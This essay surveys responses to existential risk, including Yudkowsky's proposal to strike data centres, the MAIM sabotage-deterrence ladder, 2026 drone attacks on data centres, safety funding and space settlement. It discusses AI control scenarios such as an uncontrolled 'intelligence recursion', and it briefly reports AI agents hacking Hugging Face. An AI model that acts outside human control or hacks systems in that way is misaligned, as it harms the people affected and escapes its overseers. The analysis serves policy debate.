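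Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause. Yudkowsky replied to his critics within days that he had not suggested using nuclear weapons and still supported the taboo against using them first. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. But he had also written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, so Vice's headline had some basis, though it was harsh.

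Suppose that a data centre has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that an air strike would remove this danger but have a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill a billion people and have a 5% chance of leading to human extinction. The expected death toll is about 80 million if the data centre is left alone and at least 100 million if it is struck, so someone who counts only people now alive should not order the strike. But the strike would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, so someone who follows maxipok should order it. Yudkowsky puts the chance that the data centre kills everyone far above 1%, in which case both people should order the strike.

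He insisted that he was calling for lawful force, the kind that backs every law and treaty, rather than violence by private individuals. He conceded that treaties usually bind only the countries that sign them and that an alliance ready to bomb outsiders would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. Without that attack, he thought, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

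Israel's raid on Osirak is a poor precedent for lawful force. A reader of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that the raid was illegal and that no treaty authorized it, although the reader thought Israel was right. The Security Council condemned it unanimously. The reader added that nuclear weapons spread much less than experts had feared, without any treaty to bomb suspected reactors. It is also unclear whether the raid worked. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that it pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret programme that was harder to find. A government whose data centre was bombed might similarly spread its next one over many small sites.

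Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt his plan. MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 puts the threat to outsiders more diplomatically.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed relying on the threat of sabotage before there is any treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Each power will therefore be ready to disable the other's project, and knowing this should make each hesitate to begin one.

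They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It has a ladder of steps, from mild to severe:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disrupting a data centre or its power plant |
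| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would usually be enough. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a saboteur could pass off much of the damage as bad luck. Moving a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

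They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the standoff has to be maintained. They say states should make the ladder of escalation clear to each other, put large data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them. Inspections could help tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. The inspectors might be AI systems that examine the code and, to protect secrets, report only whether the owner is following the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and see it as a way to gain time for agreements that states can verify.

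The proposal drew a good deal of criticism, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) tried to answer much of it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues worried that poor intelligence would lead states to attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold noted that rivals can't easily see each other's progress and that a sudden jump could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections to reduce them. This is fair, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is also more likely to act on a false alarm.

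Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, and Rehman's group both argued that a country whose project is sabotaged loses only the project, which it would also lose by giving up. Suppose a government values victory at 100 and the project costs 10. It should go ahead if the project has more than a 10% chance of success, so its rivals have to convince it that sabotage would work at least 90% of the time. If it values victory at 1,000, that figure rises to 99%. Threatening the first government with further losses worth 90 would raise the chance of success it needs from 10% to about 53%, but such a threat belongs near the top of the ladder.

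Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival races anyway, because the rival has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and because others can be surer of its intentions if it ignores repeated warnings. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a delaying tactic, but delay is a much weaker result than the stable standoff described in the original paper.

Critics also said that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as one, and add that deterrence can work without precision. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has used one to take down its power grid. But a blackout is obvious, whereas AI may take over research too gradually for an outsider to say when the line was crossed. Abecassis thought that a recursion might also finish within days or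 weeks, before anyone could react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years. Yudkowsky, who also wants to threaten data centres, objects to ambiguity. He blames both world wars on governments that did not make clear in advance what they would fight over.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the complaint that sabotage is coercive by arguing that pursuing total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war. Their argument resembles Bostrom's earlier claim that reckless development is aggression. They compare MAIM to America's continuing efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Within six months, the United States was at war with Iran and Iranian drones were hitting American-owned data centres, which made the comparison less reassuring.

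### Data centres as targets in 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Six months later Amazon said it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

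That month Ukrainian drones also hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, and then one at Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Reuters reported in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* that the attacks appeared to be aimed at Russia's AI development. Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on its own data sites. A UN adviser called data centres the new front line and said Europe's "AI factories" should slow down, according to Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026).

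Hendrycks and colleagues were evidently right that data centres are hard to protect. These attacks are weaker evidence of whether MAIM would keep the peace, because they took place during wars that had already begun, and Russia is not a leader in AI. Nobody has tested how the United States or China would respond if a rival bombed one of its data centres in peacetime.

The attacks show how hard it would be to carry out the theory neatly. Two of the Yandex sites handled both AI and everyday services, and the strikes interrupted Russians' email, payments and navigation. All three of Yandex's supercomputers were at the sites, but the company has not said whether they survived, so the attackers may not know how much they achieved. Sberbank estimates that Russia is nine months behind the leaders, while a university close to the Kremlin estimates three to five years. A government would need much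 better information to decide when a rival had come too close to superintelligence.

Civilians would still face some danger if data centres were far from cities. The Balakovo centre gets its electricity from a nearby nuclear power station. The attack reportedly did not damage the station, but Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder also includes a data centre's power plant as a target.

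## Neglect as a reason to fund existential-risk research

Research costs far less than air strikes or worldwide surveillance, and it violates nobody's sovereignty. Bostrom put it first among his recommendations in 2002. He argued that existential risks needed more research because scholars had written less about them than about the life habits of the dung fly, though he admitted that researchers always conclude that their own field needs more research. He added in a footnote that a million dollars could vastly increase the amount of research on existential risks, while the same sum spent on world peace would make little difference.

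He thought the research was neglected because safety from extinction is a public good. If that is why funding has been scarce, many of the best projects are still unfunded, and the first donors should achieve a great deal.

### Counting papers

Bostrom's 2013 paper supported the claim of neglect with a chart of the number of academic papers on various subjects listed in the Scopus database in August 2012. Dung beetles and snowboarding each had far more papers than human extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called the complaint "amusingly wrong-headed", arguing that somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists.

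Dung beetles are also more useful than the joke implies. They carry nutrients into pasture soil, spread seeds and may reduce greenhouse gas emissions from cattle dung, according to Hemmings et al. (2025), in *Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research*. Livestock graze on about 26% of the world's ice-free land, so the amount of research on dung beetles is probably justified, and the complaint has to be that there was too little research on human extinction.

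*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) repeated the comparison using Google Scholar, and two recent reviews of the separate fields allow a rough update.

| Search | Dung beetles | Extinction and related risks |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar, February 2019, papers since 2018 | 1,830 | 449 for "human extinction", 940 with two related terms |
| Reviews of each field, 2024 | 4,145 | 3,437 before screening, 1,105 after |

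The second row comes from Hemmings et al. and from *The state of global catastrophic risk research* by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025). Jehn and his colleagues searched for every document that mentions "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", often anywhere in its text. They then removed those that were irrelevant or had little connection to the rest, including some about patients facing a serious illness. Documents about the beetles still outnumber those about global catastrophes by almost four to one, but the gap is closing. The literature on global catastrophes grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

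These counts miss a lot of relevant work because its authors use other terms. Jehn and colleagues sorted the documents into ten clusters by shared references, and nuclear war did not form its own cluster, although scholars have studied it for decades. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that nuclear strategy had a vast literature, to which he had nothing to add. The biosecurity literature is large enough for a separate survey, *Global trends in bioterrorism and biosecurity research publications (1997–2025)* (2026). The 2019 comparison included the caveat that governments probably spend far more on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles. Much of that work never appears in a journal.

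So the counts are poor evidence that the world ignored nuclear war or disease, but better evidence that few people studied extinction itself or dangers that no existing discipline covered. Bostrom worried in 2013 that new money would go to minor risks that established researchers could study with familiar methods. He was partly right. Artificial intelligence, which he wanted people to study, now has the most papers, with climate change close behind. But molecular nanotechnology and totalitarianism, which he also listed, have no clusters of their own.

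### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

In the 2010s the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours turned this sort of reasoning into a general method for comparing causes. Importance means how much good it would do to solve a problem, tractability means how much progress extra effort brings, and neglectedness means how few resources the problem already receives. Cotton-Barratt, who also suggested adding a second aim to maxipok, helped to define the three so that they multiply together:

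good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness. Another $1 million doubles the funding of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 1% to that of a field with $100 million.

This suggests that the donation does 100 times as much good in the small field, but that is too generous, because the money becomes less useful as the field grows. A common assumption is that progress rises with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of the budget achieves the same amount. The gain from an extra million is then:

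- ln(2) − ln(1) = 0.693 in the field with $1 million
- ln(101) − ln(100) = 0.00995 in the field with $100 million

The small field gains about 70 times as much, if the two problems are equally important and tractable.

Cotton-Barratt justifies the logarithm on the grounds that people rarely know how hard a research problem is. Suppose that solving one will cost between $1 million and $1 billion, and that each tenfold range is equally likely. Before the work starts, the second million has a 10% chance of solving the problem and the 101st has a 0.14% chance, again a ratio of 70. If the first $100 million has already failed, the solution must cost more than that, so the chance for the next million rises to 0.43%. A million spent in the small field is then 23 times as likely to solve the problem.

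A logarithmic model of the value of funding works poorly for very small fields. Taken literally, it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, but a laboratory that needs $10 million of equipment may get nothing from its first million.

A more serious objection is that a field may be neglected because it is hopeless. If a 1% increase in resources brings one-seventieth as much progress in the small field as in the large one, the small field's advantage disappears. Neglect can even be evidence of hopelessness, since other funders may have looked at the problem and sensibly decided not to fund it.

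Bostrom's economic argument is a good reply. If half of all fields are hopeless, and funders ignore 90% of the hopeless ones and 30% of the promising ones, then a neglected field has a 75% chance of being hopeless. But if nobody can profit from a solution, funders might ignore 80% of the promising fields too, and the chance that a neglected field is hopeless falls to 53%. Neglect is weak evidence against a field when there is another good explanation for the neglect. This does not show that more funding would help. The best way to find out is to look at what earlier funding achieved.

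### Asteroids, colliders and pandemics

In 2002, Bostrom's fifth recommendation was to support programmes against particular dangers. He thought some of these dangers could be reduced fairly cheaply.

Asteroid surveys did best. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Astronomers had done so by about 2011, although NASA spent only around $4 million a year on the search for much of that time. They have now found about 95%. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hitting Earth at one in 6,000 in an average century, but only one in 120,000 in the next hundred years, because none of the known ones is on course to hit. The surveys lowered the estimated risk without deflecting any asteroids.

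Smaller asteroids are harder to find. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across, but astronomers have still found fewer than half. NASA plans to launch a space telescope in 2027 to look for them. An impact by one of these smaller asteroids could destroy a region but would be very unlikely to end humanity, so the extra money now buys little protection from extinction.

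Nobody set up the watchdog that Bostrom wanted for hazardous physics experiments. He had complained that reviews often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. When people feared in 2008 that CERN's new particle collider might create a black hole or some other destructive object, CERN asked five physicists to review the danger, and four of them worked at CERN. The physicists argued that cosmic rays had produced more violent collisions throughout the history of the universe without destroying the Earth or the stars. Their argument was good and the collider has done no harm, but this was the kind of review that Bostrom had criticized. A watchdog would have been cheap, and though it probably would have reached the same conclusion, more people might have believed it.

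Pandemic preparedness has had mixed results. The United States greatly increased spending on biological defence after somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. The FBI later concluded that the culprit was a scientist who worked on anthrax defences at an American army laboratory, so this kind of spending can also create danger. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries. Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans. But regulators approved the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, which would have been impossible without decades of earlier research.

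Astronomers can measure progress by estimating how many asteroids they have not yet found. Health officials have no similar count of unprepared hospitals or missing masks that reliably predicts what will happen in an outbreak. AI alignment researchers are even worse off because they disagree about which problems remain.

### Thorstad on the value of a safer century

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad challenged claims about the importance of reducing existential risk. He argued that people who think the risk is very high should value reducing it less, because a dangerous world probably does not have a long future to protect.

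His simplest model assumes that every century is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction, *r*. Reducing the risk in this century alone by a fraction *f* is then worth *f* centuries of life, whatever the value of *r*. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to four and a half. If the risk is 1%, humanity can expect 99 more centuries, and halving this century's risk also adds half a century. Half a century of life for everyone is an enormous benefit, but far smaller than the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's estimate.

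In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad examined Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves 10^8 lives on average. Those lives are spread over ten million centuries. To have even a one in 10^8 chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to keep its average risk below about two in a million per century, so a cut that sounds tiny requires extreme safety for a very long time.

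The standard reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall sharply if humanity gets through it. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in flight, which can coast for a very long time if it reaches space but cannot stay in mid-air. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, halving this century's risk is worth about 1,000 centuries. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but thinks nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall.

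The case for funding does not require the huge numbers, though he is right that they depend on this prediction. Suppose that $1 billion of research cuts the risk that everyone now alive will die by a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people, that saves 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, which is cheaper than the best malaria charities. If it cuts the risk by only a thousandth of a point, each life costs $12,500 and the malaria charities are better. Nobody can measure which figure is closer, so a donor who cares only about living people has to rely heavily on judgement about how much research can reduce the risk.

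### Institutes and their patrons

Bostrom got the chance to build the field himself in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as part of a school that the computing entrepreneur James Martin had paid for. He wrote *Superintelligence* there, and Ord wrote *The Precipice*. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute followed between 2011 and 2014.

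Much of the later funding came from people influenced by effective altruism. Beard and Torres describe this as the second of three waves in the study of existential risk, in which an ethical concern for the long-term future took over from the transhumanism of the first.

The Oxford institute closed on 16 April 2024 because of decisions by the university's philosophy faculty, not a lack of money. Relations between the two had become very bad, and in 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Donors had been willing to fund more work than the university would allow, a problem that the theory of public goods does not cover.

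By then most of the money was going to AI. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

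Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the largest funders as of 1 November:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
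| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | About $0.57 billion | About $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice because a few of these funders give to each other. They also mix firm figures with guesses. The 2025 figure used here for Coefficient is higher than the one Coefficient reports because it includes a wider fund for catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients.

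Still, funding in 2026 is more than three times what it was in 2025, so if returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar achieves less than a third of what it did then. Most of the increase also comes from people who were already convinced. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been giving for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in many new ones.

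More funding may come from people who got rich from AI. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) interviewed Alexander Berger about the expected surge in donations. Some would come from staff at Anthropic, whose founders have made large pledges that are not legally binding. Donors who own shares in an AI company may be reluctant to fund work that threatens the company's value. Manifund reports that Coefficient tries to avoid this conflict by giving a malaria charity the shares it gets from investing in AI safety companies. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

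### Companies, governments and people

Charities provide only part of the total spending. AI companies pay for much safety research but do not publish comparable budgets, and safety would be hard to separate from product development if they did. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began with £15 million, now has over £27 million from governments, charities and companies. In the United States, two government research agencies are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI.

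Counting people avoids some of these problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on subjects such as policy. The same author had estimated 400 for 2022. Readers replied that the new figure was probably much too low because it left out dozens of organizations, and they questioned the method for counting staff at the leading companies.

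Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, put the number of people working on safety at those companies at 373, or about 3.4% of their staff. The total depends on which jobs count as safety work, since studying alignment, testing models for weaknesses, moderating content and writing policy are very different jobs. Safety staffing also differs widely between companies, with reports of about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Adding the column's figure to the 1,100 would count many people twice.

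Coefficient's staff argue in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that funding has grown faster than the number of people able to spend it well. They used to rely more on applications, but found that nobody was applying to do some of the most important work, so they began looking for founders themselves. This takes far more staff time per dollar, and they had to close one of their calls for proposals to make time for it. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI safety grants, so each is responsible for roughly $13 million a year.

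The early money has had some visible results. Smith recounts that in July 2026 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI then called on Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient had helped to start. Assembling such a group after the attack would have been very difficult. This supports Bostrom's argument for paying for expertise before anyone needs it, though one success is weak evidence about the average grant.

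### Neglected compared with what?

AI safety is no longer neglected by the standards of 2002. Bostrom's million dollars would now add only about 0.05% to what charities expect to spend on it in a year.

Charitable funding for AI safety is still very small compared with spending on AI itself. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, or about $700 for every dollar that charities gave to AI safety. This is the right comparison if safety researchers have to test and correct every new model, because their budget then has to grow with the industry and can fall behind even if it triples. If they instead have to answer a fixed set of scientific questions, the cost doesn't depend on how many data centres are built.

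Other existential risks now look more neglected than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculated that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by September 2026, but they are still much smaller than its AI grants.

Charities spend only tens of millions of dollars a year on reducing the risk of nuclear war. If the figure is $50 million, the logarithmic formula implies that an extra million adds about 37 times as much progress there as in AI safety. A donor should then prefer AI safety only if its importance and tractability combined are at least 37 times as great. But the US government spends more than $2 billion a year on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. If that money is counted, the nuclear field is at least as crowded as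 AI safety. Whether to count it depends on whether charities and governments do the same kind of work. They often do not, because officials cannot easily campaign against their own government's nuclear policy.

Some work within AI safety is also neglected. In July 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million, the same sum as in Bostrom's footnote. It received 581 applications and funded 33 projects, with an average grant of about $30,000. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 projects they thought worth funding got nothing from that round. That same year, the largest funder was struggling to find enough people to distribute its money.

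## Space settlement as insurance against extinction

Bostrom warned that space settlement could lead to disaster and did not recommend it, although people often include it among the responses to existential risk proposed in 2002. The abstract of the draft he posted in May 2001 does not mention it.

Bostrom had in mind a slow disaster, which he took from the economist Robin Hanson's paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons". Suppose some settlers keep part of their wealth for art and comfort and double their number of colonies in each round of voyages, while others spend everything on new ships and triple theirs. If both groups start with the same number of colonies, the second has about 58 times as many after ten rounds. Space could eventually fill up with settlers who do nothing except settle. Bostrom thought such a race might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so the only way to avoid it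 might be never to start.

Bostrom used the absence of visible aliens as a clue to the odds of disaster. He thought that finding traces of independent life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that whatever stops civilizations from colonizing the galaxy comes after the origin of life. The absence of visible aliens is also a reason to doubt that settlement protects anyone. If many civilizations had survived by settling other worlds, astronomers would probably have noticed one by now.

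Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, listed "space colonization races" as a risk and suggested a refuge on Earth instead. It would be deep underground, easy to defend and stocked for a decade or more. A quarantined population would live there at all times, with tools for farming when they came out. He offered the refuge only as an illustration and thought research was probably a better use of the money.

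### People who did recommend it

The best-known advocate of settlement was the physicist Stephen Hawking. *Colonies in space may be only hope, says Hawking* (Highfield, 2001) reported his views in the *Daily Telegraph* five weeks after the attacks of 11 September. According to the *Mail & Guardian*, Hawking worried more about biology than about nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons need large facilities and a deadly virus could be made in a small laboratory. He did not think humanity would survive the next thousand years unless it spread into space. *Humans doomed without space colonies, says Hawking* (Molloy, 2001), a mailing list post, shared a Space.com report in which an expert on doomsday scenarios called this prediction "fatalistic and highly unlikely".

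The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott wrote in *New Scientist* that humans will probably last about as long as other species if they stay on one planet. The average mammal species lasts about two million years. Gott also worried that people would stop flying in space before they had settled anywhere. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he applied a rule he had proposed in 1993. Under this rule, if you observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of it. When that middle period starts, 2.5% of the thing's life has passed and 97.5% remains, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. When the period ends, its future is 1/39 as long as its past.

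Human spaceflight was about 45 years old at the time, so by Gott's rule it would last between 14 months and 1,755 more years, with an even chance of ending within another 45. Gott therefore wanted a self-supporting colony on Mars within that time, and thought this could be done without launching more tonnage than people had in the previous 45 years. The rule uses no information about rockets, budgets or politics, so it is a very rough guide. But governments do lose interest in space, as the United States did after the Moon landings.

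Researchers who study extinction also took up the idea. Jason Matheny wrote in a 2007 paper that colonizing space sooner could reduce the risk of extinction, because a species with a wider range is harder to wipe out. He cited Gott and the philosopher John Leslie, whose 1996 book on human extinction Bostrom had called excellent. A year later, *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, by Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny, called settlement "perhaps the most effective means" of reducing the risk, but added that refuges on Earth would probably be cheaper.

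### How the insurance works

A second settlement helps if a disaster can destroy one without destroying the other. Suppose there are *n* self-sufficient settlements, counting Earth. Over some period, each has a chance *p* of dying out from a cause of its own, and there is a chance *c* of a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. The chance of extinction is:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

The table shows the result for two worlds with the same total risk at the start.

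| Settlements | Shared risk 5%, separate risk 10% | Shared risk 10%, separate risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The second settlement provides almost all of the benefit. Adding more settlements cannot bring the risk below *c*, so any large further reduction requires work on the shared dangers.

The second settlement can be less safe than Earth, but it has to be able to survive without it. If a Mars colony had a 50% chance of failing independently of Earth, the risk in the first column would fall from 14.5% to about 9.8%. If an otherwise sound colony had only a 20% chance of surviving once the supply ships stopped, the risk would fall only to 12.8%.

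Gott went further in DW's interview *A tale of two camps and possibly two planets* (2017), which reports his view that colonizing Mars would double humanity's chance of survival. In the formula, a second settlement multiplies that chance by 1 + *p*. This comes close to doubling it only if each planet is almost certain to die out, which is a reasonable assumption over millions of years but not over one century. The benefit also grows over time if survivors can resettle a lost world. If the figures in the first column are risks per century and every lost world is resettled before the next century begins, the chance of lasting Hawking's thousand years rises from 21% to 54%.

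### Which dangers would reach both planets

Dangers differ a great deal in how far two planets would share them.

| Danger | Would it reach a settlement on Mars? |
|---|---|
| Asteroid | No. One asteroid hits one planet |
| Pandemic | Probably not, if the settlers quarantine arrivals, though somebody could carry the disease there on purpose |
| Nuclear war | Perhaps. Mars is out of range of existing missiles, but the settlers might be allies of one side |
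| Hostile superintelligence | Probably, by radio or by spacecraft |
| Collapse of empty space into a more stable state | Yes |

The trip to Mars takes about six months and would be a good quarantine, because most infections would become apparent on the way. Hawking's warning about a virus is therefore one of the better arguments for settlement, although a disease designed to stay hidden for years might still reach the settlers.

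The philosopher Ian Stoner, who thinks people should leave Mars alone for scientific reasons, objected that a colony there would protect against very little. He argued that settlers would bring war and environmental destruction with them. An asteroid might set civilization back by centuries, but he found it hard to imagine one that killed every human being. The dinosaurs died, he wrote, "because they lacked blankets". Joseph Gottlieb, a philosopher at Texas Tech University, replied in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars, even if the settlers could fight one of their own. He is right, since the formula requires only that the wars on the two planets do not happen at the same time.

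But Stoner's point about asteroids is reasonable, and it also applies to other natural hazards. Settlement protects best against the least likely disasters. Ćirković and his co-authors put the chance that any one natural hazard will wipe out humanity at less than one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. If those were the only dangers, settling space would not be urgent.

Distance might help against some of the dangers that Bostrom ranked highest in 2002, such as self-replicating machines, nuclear war and engineered disease. It would not help if people are living in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off, or if a superintelligence converts the whole solar system, including Mars, into a computer.

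### A century without cover

Space settlement can't insure humanity against extinction until a colony can survive without Earth. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that building a Mars colony that could feed a million people would take at least a hundred years. The Independent reported that Hawking also came to think self-sustaining colonies were about a century away, and that humanity would have to be "very careful" in the meantime.

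Besides food, settlers on Mars would need machines to make air, and factories to make spare parts for the machines. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Mars's low gravity. Gottlieb suggests that the settlers could, if necessary, build a rotating station in orbit for pregnancy and birth. Making the whole planet habitable could take tens of thousands of years.

In his 2013 FAQ, Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%. A colony that becomes independent only at the end of the century would not reduce that risk. It could protect humanity in later centuries, but humanity would first have to survive this one by other means. Gottlieb replies that nobody should wait until they are near death to buy health insurance, and that a project this slow has to start early. This is a fair reason to begin,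 but not to prioritize settlement over work that could reduce the risk within a decade.

A less ambitious colony might be useful sooner. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that settlers only need to live without Earth long enough to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic, and can then return. A colony with ten years of supplies and a working ship could do that long before it could feed a million people. But it would then be a distant refuge, and would have to compete with refuges on Earth.

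### Shelters on Earth

In *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, Nick D and Rob S (2019), who started on opposite sides of this question, compared the cost of sheltering about 16,000 people on Earth and on Mars. On Earth, an office building the size of the Pentagon would house them for roughly $1 billion, or $250,000 a family, before the cost of food, energy and medical care. For Mars, they scaled down Elon Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a city of a million, which gave $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. This method probably understates the cost of a Mars settlement, because a small town needs nearly as many kinds of factory as a large one.

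Launches are getting cheaper. The space shuttle cost $54,500 for each kilogram it put into orbit. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has cut that cost by a factor of about 20 with its Falcon 9 and hopes to reach $10 per kilogram with its larger Starship. But even if launches were free, settlers would still have to survive after they arrived.

Biosphere 2 showed how hard it can be to sustain people in a closed habitat. In September 1991 eight people sealed themselves into a three-acre greenhouse in Arizona for two years. Over 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9% to 14.5% of the air because bacteria in the rich soil consumed it. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic until staff outside pumped in more oxygen, help that a Mars colony would not have. Nick D and Rob S, one of whom had argued for space settlement, concluded that people should build shelters on Earth first.

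Building many shelters can also compensate for the unreliability of each one. If ten shelters each had only a 20% chance of lasting through a disaster, and they failed independently, there would be an 89% chance that at least one survived. Different countries could use different designs so that a single flaw did not ruin them all. After most disasters, the survivors would come out to a planet that still had air, water and soil, and even after a nuclear winter Earth would be much easier to live on than Mars.

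Gottlieb prefers Mars because it is further away, and he notes that other researchers have questioned how much refuges would help. Distance matters if the attackers want to kill everyone, since they could search for shelters on Earth. Nick D and Rob S found another advantage. A government can quickly close a shelter to save money, but bringing thousands of settlers home would cost billions, so a colony might survive after enthusiasm for it fades. That cost would be a disadvantage for settlers who wanted to leave a failing colony.

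### War between worlds

Some critics think space settlement would make extinction more likely. Torres argued in 2018 that people who spread through space would evolve into different species with different religions and politics. These species would live too far apart for a common government to keep the peace, and each would have reason to fear an attack. Torres concluded that this would lead to endless insecurity and enormous suffering.

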